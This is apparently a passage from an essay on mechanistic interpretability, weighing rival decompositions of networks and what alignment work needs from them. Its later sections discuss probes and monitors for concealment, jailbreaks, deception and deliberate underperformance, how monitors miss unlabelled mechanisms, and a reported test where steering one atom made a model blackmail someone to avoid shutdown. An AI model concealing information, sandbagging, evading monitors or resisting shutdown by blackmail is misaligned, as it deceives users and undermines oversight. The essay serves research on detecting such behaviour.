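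The best reply is to use length only to choose among accounts that have already passed causal tests. Researchers can sometimes measure an account of the computation more directly with compact proofs because, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note, a better understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs. So far, researchers have mostly written these proofs for small networks, such as those that combine permutations.

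### Rare mechanisms

A short description may leave out something important because it rarely happens. In Mencattini and colleagues' simplified setting, omitting a concept from an SAE with one concept per atom increases the average error by exactly that concept's probability. Leaving out a concept that occurs once in 100 million inputs therefore barely increases the average error.

The same problem arises when we count bits. Suppose a rare mechanism takes 12,288 bits to describe, the size of one rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 weight matrix at 8 bits per number. If leaving it out adds 50 bits each time it acts, it must act about 246 times before including it makes the total description shorter. At one occurrence per 100 million inputs, that takes about 25 billion inputs. With less data, the shortest description omits the mechanism, even if the mechanism makes the network do something disastrous.

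Bushnaq and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off for barely used circuits. Dropping them makes a description much shorter, and its predictions stay right in almost every case they expect to care about. They suggest producing descriptions at several levels of detail from a single decomposition. A researcher could then start with the most important pieces and add others until the account is accurate enough. For rare mechanisms, limiting the error on every input instead of the average error would also help, as would giving more weight to inputs where a mistake would be serious.

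These changes help only if the data include an input that triggers the mechanism. Otherwise, an account of the activations will miss it. An account of the weights has an advantage because the mechanism is in the weights even when no input triggers it. If the pieces and the leftover must add up to the original matrix, the mechanism has to be somewhere among them. But it may be in the leftover, or in a piece that seems unimportant on every input tested, so a researcher could account for all the weights and still not know the mechanism is there.

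## Prediction on new inputs, and the case for several accounts

Two accounts of a network can make the same predictions for every input researchers have tried but differ on a new one. A natural response is to judge each account by how well it predicts the network's behaviour on inputs not used to construct it. If several accounts still do equally well, we have to ask whether only one of them can be right.

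### Why a causal match is not enough

Geiger and colleagues accept a definition of implementation on which a network can implement almost any algorithm, but they expect more from an explanation. Their argument has four steps:

1. If we only want to explain one fixed behaviour of one network at one moment, any exact causal match will do.
2. We almost never want only that. We see a small sample of what a network does, we may train it further, and a task such as "summarise this text" has no complete list of cases.
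3. A good explanation should therefore also predict what the network will do in new circumstances.
4. An account can do this reliably only if its parts are "native" to how the network works, so that new inputs affect those parts in the right way.

They illustrate the third step with a child who can do the earlier task with two shapes and two faces. If the child does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, and can also tell up from down, the child should succeed with two shapes and two arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude the internal state we labelled "same" meant at most "same expression", or something similarly narrow.

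The fourth step is the weakest because Geiger and colleagues don't define "native". If it means "generalises well", the step is true but uninformative. If it means "linear", the step is substantive, but some small recurrent networks are counterexamples. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task. So it seems best to treat good prediction as evidence that the parts are native, rather than deciding beforehand which parts are.

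In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with two names, for example, testing the flexible mappings on new names exposed the ones that had learned the task themselves, but it left more than one mapping for the trained model.

### Predicting when a model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a model's causal variables helps predict its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They mainly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks.

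In one task, the model must output whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and outputs yes if both are true. Huang and colleagues located such variables with distributed alignment search, which allows only linear mappings.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed these variables properly on a new question. Suppose the new question asks whether a price of 5 lira is between 3 and 8 lira. The researchers take a question the model already answered correctly, such as whether $7 is between $2 and $6, where the answer is no. They copy the activation for "below the upper bound" from the lira question into this run. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be yes. If the model's answers match the algorithm's across many such runs, the researchers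 predict that its answer to the lira question is right.

They compared this with two more familiar methods. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each method gives every answer a score, and the table reports how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The confidence column shows the best of four versions.

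| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Two names: names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts: different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
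| Following an instruction: reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. But the probe scored higher on familiar price questions, with 0.955 against 0.907. A researcher who tested only those questions would have chosen the probe, which did little better than guessing when the currency changed.

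Knowing the location of the causal variables explained only part of the advantage. A probe that Huang and colleagues trained on the activations holding those variables also scored 0.955 on familiar price questions, but only 0.693 after the change of currency. Most of the remaining gain came from using the algorithm to work out what each intervention should do. The gain also depended on how they read the model's output. The 0.856 came from extracting the answer from the text, while comparing the first few tokens gave 0.624.

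The method is less useful when researchers know little about the mechanism. The multiple-choice questions cover subjects from law to algebra, and the algorithm describes only the format they share. On familiar questions of this kind, confidence scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation (0.810 versus 0.785).

These results support Geiger and colleagues' claim that causal variables help with prediction. The results are weaker evidence for choosing between rival accounts, because Huang and colleagues started from one accepted algorithm for each task and compared it with methods that use no algorithm. Huang and colleagues also predicted only whether the model's answer would be right, not which wrong answer it would give.

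Huang and colleagues suggest using prediction to break ties. When two parts of a network both seem to hold the same variable and have similar interchange intervention accuracy, they would prefer the part that better predicts the model's mistakes. Higher accuracy generally went with better prediction, but the relationship disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but were poor predictors, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. Preferring the better predictor is sensible for catching mistakes, but it doesn't show that the early activations are spurious, because a step that always works can still be part of the mechanism.

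### When the predictions are equally good

Philosophers call a choice between theories underdetermined when incompatible theories fit the evidence equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes underdetermination as a structural feature of inference from finite evidence and adds that no amount of data can remove it without further assumptions. These claims differ because the first may describe only the evidence collected so far. Researchers who study networks can easily collect more, since they can run any input and change any weight.

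Researchers can start by looking for an input on which the accounts predict different outputs, such as the list [1,2,4] for a network that either sorts or looks for duplicates. If no such input can occur, the accounts may still predict different effects from intervening on the intermediate steps or from further training. Suppose we retrain a network to give a new answer for blue squares. If it uses a separate "blue" part, we might expect its answers for blue circles to change as well. But whether they change also depends on the training method, so the result would be weaker evidence than that from a direct intervention.

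In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend designing interventions that distinguish between competing accounts of what a part does. They give an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to move, neurons on both sides of its brain show a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. One side might sustain the pattern by itself, the two sides might hold duplicate copies, or they might depend on each other. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, the pattern there soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it had not recovered by the end of the wait. The results fit a mixed account in which either side can sustain the pattern and restore it in the other.

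Other ties would remain however many experiments were run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that two minimal explanations may be mirror images under a symmetry of the model, in which case no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them. The earlier circuit with two copies of its input is an example, and both of its tied accounts were incomplete. So an exact tie can be a reason to look for a third account.

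### Realism about mechanisms

Realists think that a trained network contains a definite mechanism, which researchers can describe correctly or incorrectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version they call the Explanatory View. They argue that a network that generalises must have learned some structure in its training data, so its internal steps are an implicit explanation of how it reaches its answers. They call the idealised form of this explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer.

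Their main argument adapts one that Hilary Putnam, who also wrote the proof about rocks, made famous in the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation, for example, relies on relativity's accurate predictions. If relativity were badly wrong, this success would be a miracle, so the theory is probably close to the truth, and the things it describes probably exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument twice. First, networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, if a researcher's account predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations work as representations, it would be a surprising coincidence if the account bore no resemblance to the ur-explanation.

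The second step is persuasive when the account predicts results it was not fitted to. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings also had high scores, but these were not a coincidence that needed explaining, because the mappings were trained to achieve them. Wu and colleagues' account of how networks combine permutations is a better case, since it led to tight guarantees about networks' accuracy.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, which doesn't follow. Separate "blue" and "square" atoms can predict the activations just as well as a single "blue square" atom, and neither success is miraculous. The argument gives us reason to believe that both describe something real.

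The best evidence for realism comes from networks that researchers trained to use a particular mechanism. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to use different intermediate steps for the same task, so it would be wrong to say that both work the same way. Such differences probably also exist between networks when no one planned them.

A definite mechanism might still be too strange for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "alien concepts" as concepts that matter to a network's computation but cannot be translated into human ones. They conjecture that networks have few important alien concepts, but leave the arguments for this to future work.

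### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis, an ambitious form of realism, is that every variable a network uses has its own direction in activation space, and that each direction has a simple meaning people can understand on its own. If this is true, a long enough list of directions and their meanings would completely describe the network.

Good evidence supports a weaker claim, that networks represent many properties as directions. But finding many such directions doesn't show that everything in the network takes this form, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

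Simple meanings are hard to identify. It isn't clear, for example, whether "dog" or a breed such as "greyhound" is the basic concept. A variable can also have a clear role without standing for anything in the input. Many programs have a counter that records how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, we could find the direction that represents it and still not be able to name it from the texts that activate it, because we would have to know the procedure it belongs to.

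A more serious objection is that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a separate item. Suppose a chess program picks one move over another after searching through thousands of continuations. It may store the scores of the two moves, but the reason for its choice is the whole search, and no part of the program need represent that reason. Dennett called such knowledge tacit. He argued that some knowledge must be tacit, because if every rule needed another stored rule for applying it, the process would never end.

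A correct label for a direction can still leave unexplained how the network computes it. If we find an "Arabic" direction, we know that the network records whether a text is in Arabic, but it might do this by checking for Arabic letters or by analysing the grammar. These methods would give different results on Arabic written in Latin letters.

These objections count against the idea that researchers could describe a network's mechanism by listing its features without studying how the network computes and uses them. They don't refute realism in general, because the chess program has a definite mechanism and a realist can describe its search.

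### Decompositions as tools

Pragmatists judge a decomposition by what people can do with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* connects this view with Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. A constructive empiricist accepts a theory because it predicts what we can observe, without having to believe what it says about things we can't observe. Similarly, someone could use an SAE's atoms to predict and control a model without claiming that the atoms are the model's real concepts.

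The comparison is a little awkward because nothing in a network is unobservable in the usual sense. Researchers can read every activation and test what happens when they change it. A constructive empiricist would have to count the results of those tests among the things a theory must predict, which may leave little for the realist to add.

The best case for pragmatism is that an account can be useful even if its parts aren't the ones the network uses. Suppose an SAE has atoms for "blue square", "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle", while the later layers use colour and shape separately. If the network treats all pictures within each of these four groups alike, a researcher can check four cases instead of every possible picture. Programmers test software in the same way, by dividing inputs into groups that the program should handle alike. Some knowledge may consist only of separate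 cases. For example, a model that has memorised thousands of birthdays may have no general method for producing them, so an account with one entry per person would be correct.

The list of four cases is less helpful when a green square appears, because it predicts nothing about that input. An account with separate colours and shapes predicts that the network will treat the green square's shape like that of other squares. Someone who uses the list needs to know which inputs it covers, which usually requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

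Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for small networks, and they mention the pragmatic view as one response. If each explanation gives us the prediction and control we want, perhaps we don't need a unique one. They think the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' "interpretability illusion" was resolved once the two sides stated their goals. I think stating them settles only part of the dispute. Steering GPT-2 and finding where it normally gets its signal are different goals, but whether a particular layer supplies that signal is a question of fact.

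### Several accounts at once

Pluralists think that different questions can require dividing a system into different parts, and that each division can belong to a correct explanation, not merely a useful one. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often means combining models that divide it differently. A biologist may study the same animal as a member of an ecosystem, a set of organs or a collection of cells, and none of these descriptions is the only correct one.

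On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume there is a single correct dictionary. A researcher needs the broad atom to tell whether a text is mathematical and the narrow ones to tell which kind of mathematics it contains. Absorption is harder to defend this way, because an atom labelled "starts with L" that stays inactive on "lion" wrongly indicates that the word does not start with L.

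Accepting several explanations because they answer different questions also does not resolve conflicts between explanations that answer the same question. Méloux and colleagues point out that philosophers usually defend multiple explanations that have different goals or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the goal and the way of simplifying fixed and still found competing explanations.

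They offer classical mechanics as a case in which even these might coexist. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at position $x$ with velocity $v$. The Lagrangian formulation starts from the difference between two energies, and the Hamiltonian formulation starts from their sum, written with the momentum $p$ instead of the velocity:

$$L = \tfrac12 mv^2 - \tfrac12 kx^2, \qquad H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kx^2.$$

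In the Lagrangian formulation, the rate of change of $\partial L/\partial v$ equals $\partial L/\partial x$. Since $\partial L/\partial v = mv$ and $\partial L/\partial x = -kx$, mass times acceleration equals $-kx$. In the Hamiltonian formulation, $x$ changes at the rate $\partial H/\partial p = p/m$ and $p$ changes at the rate $-\partial H/\partial x = -kx$. Combining these two equations gives the same equation of motion, so both formulations predict the same movement from every starting point.

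The two formulations look more like two notations than two rival mechanisms, although Méloux and colleagues say they posit different underlying entities. Here $p = mv$ translates one into the other, and no experiment on the spring could favour either. Accounts of a network can be equivalent in this way only if they also agree about every intervention, and the rival claims about "blue" and "blue square" do not.

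### Disagreements an experiment could settle

Suppose researchers remove the "blue" atom and find that the network no longer reports the colour correctly but still reports the shape correctly. A realist will say that "blue" is one of the network's parts, a pragmatist will say that it is the better tool for removing colour, and a pluralist will say that it is the right part for this question. All three can accept the result and make the same prediction about the next object. Their disagreement is about words, unless one of them also makes a claim about other tasks or inputs.

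Pragmatists and realists may disagree more about whether to do the experiment at all. If an SAE already detects blue squares reliably, a pragmatist who only wants to detect them has no reason to find out how later layers use the colour. A realist still has a reason, because the mechanism is unknown even when the detector works.

Transfer between tasks would be a better test of realism against pluralism. Researchers could find the best decomposition for detecting a property, then check whether it is also the best for removing that property and for predicting behaviour on new inputs. A realist who believes in one correct decomposition would expect the same one to do well at all three, since the mechanism is the same. A pluralist would expect the best decomposition to differ between tasks. The decompositions compared would have to be at the same level of detail, because both sides accept that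 different tasks may need different levels.

Researchers could also take two accounts that do equally well on familiar inputs and compare their predictions on unfamiliar ones, choosing the pair so that only one passes causal tests. Realists would expect that one to predict better, while a pragmatist needn't expect either to do better. Huang and colleagues' results favour the realists here, although they compared an algorithm with simple probes.

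The strong feature hypothesis predicts that as researchers add directions to their list, the behaviour they can't explain with it will shrink towards nothing. If much of the network's knowledge is tacit, some behaviour will remain unexplained however long the list becomes. The test has to exclude directions that each fit only a single input, because any list with enough of them could reproduce the data.

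Whether training runs agree is evidence about uniqueness, but the result could be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same when the details change, such as the regions of activation space that Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs found in every run. A realist could then say that these regions are the real parts and the atoms are arbitrary axes within them. But if better methods keep finding different sets of parts that pass the same causal tests at the same level of detail, realists would have good reason to give up uniqueness, though they could still hold that each set is real.

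## What alignment work needs from a decomposition

Suppose two researchers want to know whether a language model conceals information from its users. Each has trained a dictionary on the same layer, and the two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. One dictionary has an atom labelled "concealing information". The other has no such atom but has many narrow ones, which are active when the model holds back a price in a negotiation, leaves out a diagnosis or fails to mention a software bug.

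In a simplified version, concealment has a direction $c$ and each topic $j$ has a direction $t_j$, all perpendicular and of length 1. When the model conceals something about topic $j$, the activation is $c+t_j$. The first dictionary contains $c$ and $t_j$ and needs both. The second contains $t_j$ and a narrow atom,

$$b_j = \frac{c+t_j}{\sqrt2},$$

which rebuilds the same activation by itself at strength $\sqrt2$. The researchers could argue about which dictionary contains the model's own parts, but for some purposes they don't need to know.

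### Detecting a known behaviour

A monitor for concealment needs a signal that still works on conversations unlike the ones its builders had. On topics that both dictionaries cover, the two researchers can build the same monitor. One researcher uses the strength of $c$, and the other uses the sum of the strengths of the narrow atoms, which is always $\sqrt2$ times as large. Their disagreement can cause problems only on topics that have no narrow atom.

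Alignment researchers may not need a dictionary at all, because a linear probe can learn a direction from labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well such probes and probes built from SAE atoms detected harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. Some training prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to stop a model from refusing. The final test used sets of prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data, along with harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

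The linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones. A probe with a single atom couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 atoms, the probe did well on new prompts of a familiar kind but worse on unfamiliar kinds. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful atoms should have less room to pick up misleading cues.

They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had dropped information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts. Two dictionaries with the same reconstruction error could therefore differ in how well they support a monitor. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance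 on such tasks.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the DeepMind researchers noticed that an atom for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed differences like this from the data, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws, and that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results.

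Linear probes don't always transfer so well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other kinds. They first described the activations with the training data's top 100 principal components, and then tried using only some of them:

| Directions available to the probe | Insider-trading reports | Deliberately poor test performance |
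|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components, chosen by their descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components, chosen with labelled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

To choose the 19 components, a language model read the examples at each end of every component and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to other situations. It saw no test data. The last row is an upper limit because it uses labels that nobody would have in practice.

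Principal components are a convenient set of perpendicular directions, and there is no reason to think they are the model's own parts. Choosing well among them still made the probe much better on one of the two tests. So a decomposition can help with detection without being the right one. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether their components cause deception, and a monitor can work even if they don't.

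A linear probe can also fail on a new combination of familiar features. For example, a two-dimensional layer might represent "concealment", "negotiation" and "medicine" with directions 120° apart. These directions add up to zero, so a linear probe's responses to them must too. Suppose the training data contain negotiations with concealment and open negotiations about medicine, with the features in each mixed in all proportions. A probe that separates the two kinds must respond positively to "concealment", not at all to "negotiation", and negatively to "medicine", as strongly as it does to "concealment". If the model then conceals a diagnosis, with "medicine" twice as strong as "concealment", the probe's total response is negative and it misses the concealment.

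Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of case by training on two pairs of features and holding back the third. Linear probes and SAEs failed, but an algorithm that searched for the sparsest code recovered the features. In the example, the search would correctly find one unit of "concealment" and two of "medicine", but only if researchers already had the right dictionary. Interference should be much weaker in a layer with thousands of dimensions, which may be why the DeepMind probe did so well.

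### When nobody knows what to look for

Someone has to think of concealment before they can train a probe for it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the disappointing results for SAEs come from tasks of this kind, where the concept is an input to the method. It argues that SAEs are more promising when the concept is the output, as when an auditor wants to know which unexpected properties of a text bias a model's decisions. The question-mark atom is a small example of a concept found as an output.

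Here the two dictionaries would be useful in different ways. With the first, an auditor who saw "concealing information" among the active atoms would know what to investigate. With the second, the auditor might see an atom for undisclosed prices and never connect it with the one for missing diagnoses. But the narrow atom might also point to a specific problem that the broad label hides. A misleading atom does limited harm at this stage, because the auditor can test each suggestion before acting on it.

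A newer method replaces the dictionary with descriptions in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from that description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention one. The training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than true descriptions, and two different descriptions might allow equally good rebuilding. The problem of rival accounts therefore remains, now with English descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

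### Editing a model

Someone editing a model to stop it concealing things wants to leave everything else unchanged. As with "blue" and "blue square", the two dictionaries lead to different edits. Subtracting $c$ leaves the topic $t_j$, while deleting $b_j$ removes the topic too. The second researcher could repair the edit by adding $t_j$ back, but because $\sqrt2\,b_j - t_j = c$, this is the first researcher's edit carried out one topic at a time, and it misses any topic that has no narrow atom.

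Even the atom labelled "concealing information" may be the wrong one to edit. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two transcoder atoms that seem to represent green. Both are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, and both favour words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", while suppressing the other does nothing. The second atom feeds into later atoms for the numerical colour codes in web pages. When the question is about the code for green, suppressing this atom changes the answer to the code for blue.

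They then tested whether an atom's connections to later atoms help predict its effects. In each of ten groups of similar-looking atoms, only one atom changed the answer to a given question. A language model ranked the atoms in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the right atom first, and guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each atom, 0.381 when also given the later connections, and 0.355 when given the favoured output words as well. The connections improved the ranking, but even the best score was closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking.

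The same problem arose with several atoms related to desperation. Strengthening one of them made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail someone in a test where doing so could keep it from being shut down. Strengthening the others had no effect, and their connections suggested they concerned talk about desperation. An atom for "concealing information" might likewise be active in stories about people who keep secrets without making the model keep any.

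Bushnaq and colleagues tried editing a mechanism by hand in the small language model that they had divided by parameter decomposition. They wanted every emoticon to become a surprised face, so that an "o" would follow the colon in an emoticon but not a colon anywhere else. Six pieces of one weight matrix were active almost only at the start of emoticons. They took one of these, $UV^\top$, and changed what it writes:

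$$UV^\top \;\rightarrow\; -\alpha\,\hat u_o V^\top.$$

Here $\hat u_o$ is the direction that makes "o" more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This piece's reading of the activation is negative on emoticons, and the minus sign cancels that.

They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately on other text from the whole dataset. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. With 947, it had fewer in both places.

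That is a modest result for the hand edit, especially since Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a task that suited it. They see more promise for hand edits where labelled examples are scarce. The decomposition also helped the fine-tuning somewhat, because the researchers took its training examples from places where the chosen piece mattered. They could have searched for emoticons directly, but no search that simple would find concealment.

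The hand edit tests only the half of the account about when the piece is active, because it discards what the piece originally wrote. Its success is therefore evidence that the piece recognises emoticons, but not that anyone understood what the model did with them. That half may be enough for editing. Rival accounts do some harm because they imply different edits, but researchers can try each edit and keep the one with the fewest side effects, at least on the inputs they think to check.

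### Forecasting conduct in new situations

The choice between the dictionaries matters more if we want to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Suppose a company plans to use it for legal advice, a topic missing from both researchers' data. If later layers respond to $c$ whatever the topic, concealment learned in negotiations could carry over to legal advice. If the model has a separate mechanism for each topic, we can infer little from its behaviour in negotiations about how it will give legal advice. Both accounts fit all the existing data, so a company that relied on the wrong one could be wrong about whether the model will conceal things from its clients.

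An intervention could help decide between the accounts. The researchers could add $c$ to the activations during a legal conversation and see whether the model starts to withhold information. If it does so across many topics that have no narrow atom, the first account becomes much more plausible. They would still have to find out which legal questions activate $c$, which depends on the earlier layers.

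Some evidence suggests that knowing a model's mechanisms helps people forecast its behavior. Huang and colleagues, for example, used mechanisms to predict when a model would answer wrongly. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, by the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), describes an example involving CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't revealed this, and pointing out that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so people can predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

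Bushnaq and colleagues used their parameter decomposition to make a smaller forecast. After the text "< u , v", their model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. The pieces that detected the open bracket didn't seem to depend on the comma, which suggested that the model might also close the bracket straight after "u". Its top prediction there was ">", but with a probability of only 0.119. Straight after the comma, it did not predict a bracket, perhaps because a comma means that more is coming.

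A short account can be a poor basis for a forecast even if it gives the right answer. For the same text, a set of 14 pieces predicted the closing bracket when all the supposedly unimportant pieces were removed, but the prediction failed completely when an adversary chose which of those other pieces to leave on. The larger account, which passed that test for the prediction after "u", had 162 pieces.

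### Ruling out a hidden mechanism

Suppose the company wants to be sure that the model has no mechanism for concealing information. A researcher with only the second dictionary could search every label for "concealing information", find nothing and report that the model is safe, even though the dictionary rebuilds the activations perfectly and every narrow atom contains the signal. If someone had named those atoms after their topics, such as "price negotiation" or "diagnosis", even a careful reader of the labels would miss the signal.

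In practice, dictionaries also leave out features. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. It also pointed out that a dictionary could capture only half of a model's features, or only a tenth, and still increase prediction error only slightly. An atom missing from a dictionary might have appeared if the same SAE had started from a different random seed.

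So this use requires a complete decomposition, but not necessarily a unique one. If two accounts each covered everything the model could do, and each implied that the model never conceals anything, the company could rely on either and ignore their differences. Rival accounts do harm when someone mistakes a list of familiar labels for a complete account. Disagreement between accounts can even be useful, because an atom that appears in only one dictionary gives researchers something to look for in the other.

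Testing a model's behaviour on random conversations can't rule out rare behaviours. If a behaviour never occurs in $n$ random conversations, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$. To show that it happens less than once in a billion conversations, we would need to test about three billion. Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like those in the sample, and a user trying to trigger the behaviour won't choose conversations at random.

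The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes its plan to detect structure in a model as it forms during training, then use that structure to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour. Given a description of the likely inputs, the estimate would include the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if no test had produced one. Training could then reduce that probability.

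If this plan worked, researchers could bound the risk without naming every part of the model. They would still need an estimate that accounted for whatever structure makes the failure possible. Winer presents the plan as a hope and lists several ingredients it needs, so for now it describes what completeness might look like but doesn't provide a way to achieve it.

### Do safety cases need the actual mechanism?

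Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's team announced its own change in December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main long-term aim had been to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

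Part of the reason is that a model's writing may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also wants to find the causes of past incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. It already uses monitors supported by tools that turn activations into text, although the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

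These priorities fit monitoring and editing well, because a monitor has to work and an edit has to have the right effects, whatever the model's true parts are. Investigating an incident is more demanding, because an atom that was active during a cyberattack may have played no part in causing it, like the second "green" atom. But investigators need to explain only one episode, and they can replay it with parts of the model changed.

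One objection is that this won't be enough for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use for some purpose. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a system's parts work together as a whole. There are far too many possible inputs to test, and explanations of individual decisions don't show how the system will respond to new inputs. They cite the EU's AI Act, under which people who oversee high-risk systems should understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations and be able to monitor them and intervene. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the related point that better interpretability could help set bounds on the errors a system might make.

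They are right that testing can't cover every input, but this doesn't mean every safety case needs an account of the whole system. In their own example, one fact about CLIP's neurons is enough to predict a whole class of mistakes. It is hard to know which fact to look for, and a systematic study has an advantage over a set of separate tools in finding it. Meeting the AI Act requirements they cite also takes less than a full mechanism. Those requirements include monitoring and intervening, which are the first two uses above, and knowing a system's relevant limitations, which is closer to forecasting than to making a complete inventory of its parts.

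How much a safety case needs from a decomposition depends on what the case claims. A company could argue that its monitor catches most known kinds of concealment and that the model has no access to anything dangerous. That argument needs good test results and secure systems, not the right dictionary. If the company instead claims that the model would never conceal a serious fault in any situation, Kästner and Crook's objection applies in full. Successful monitors and edits could not establish that claim, however many there were, because each covers only the behaviour that someone thought of.

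No current method can support the stronger claim for a large model. Even in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, the decomposition failed under a determined search. A company deciding now whether to release a model can't wait for a complete account, but it can limit its claim to what it has tested. It might say that the signal for concealment stays weak across a specified range of legal conversations, and that deliberately strengthening the signal sets off the monitor before the model answers.
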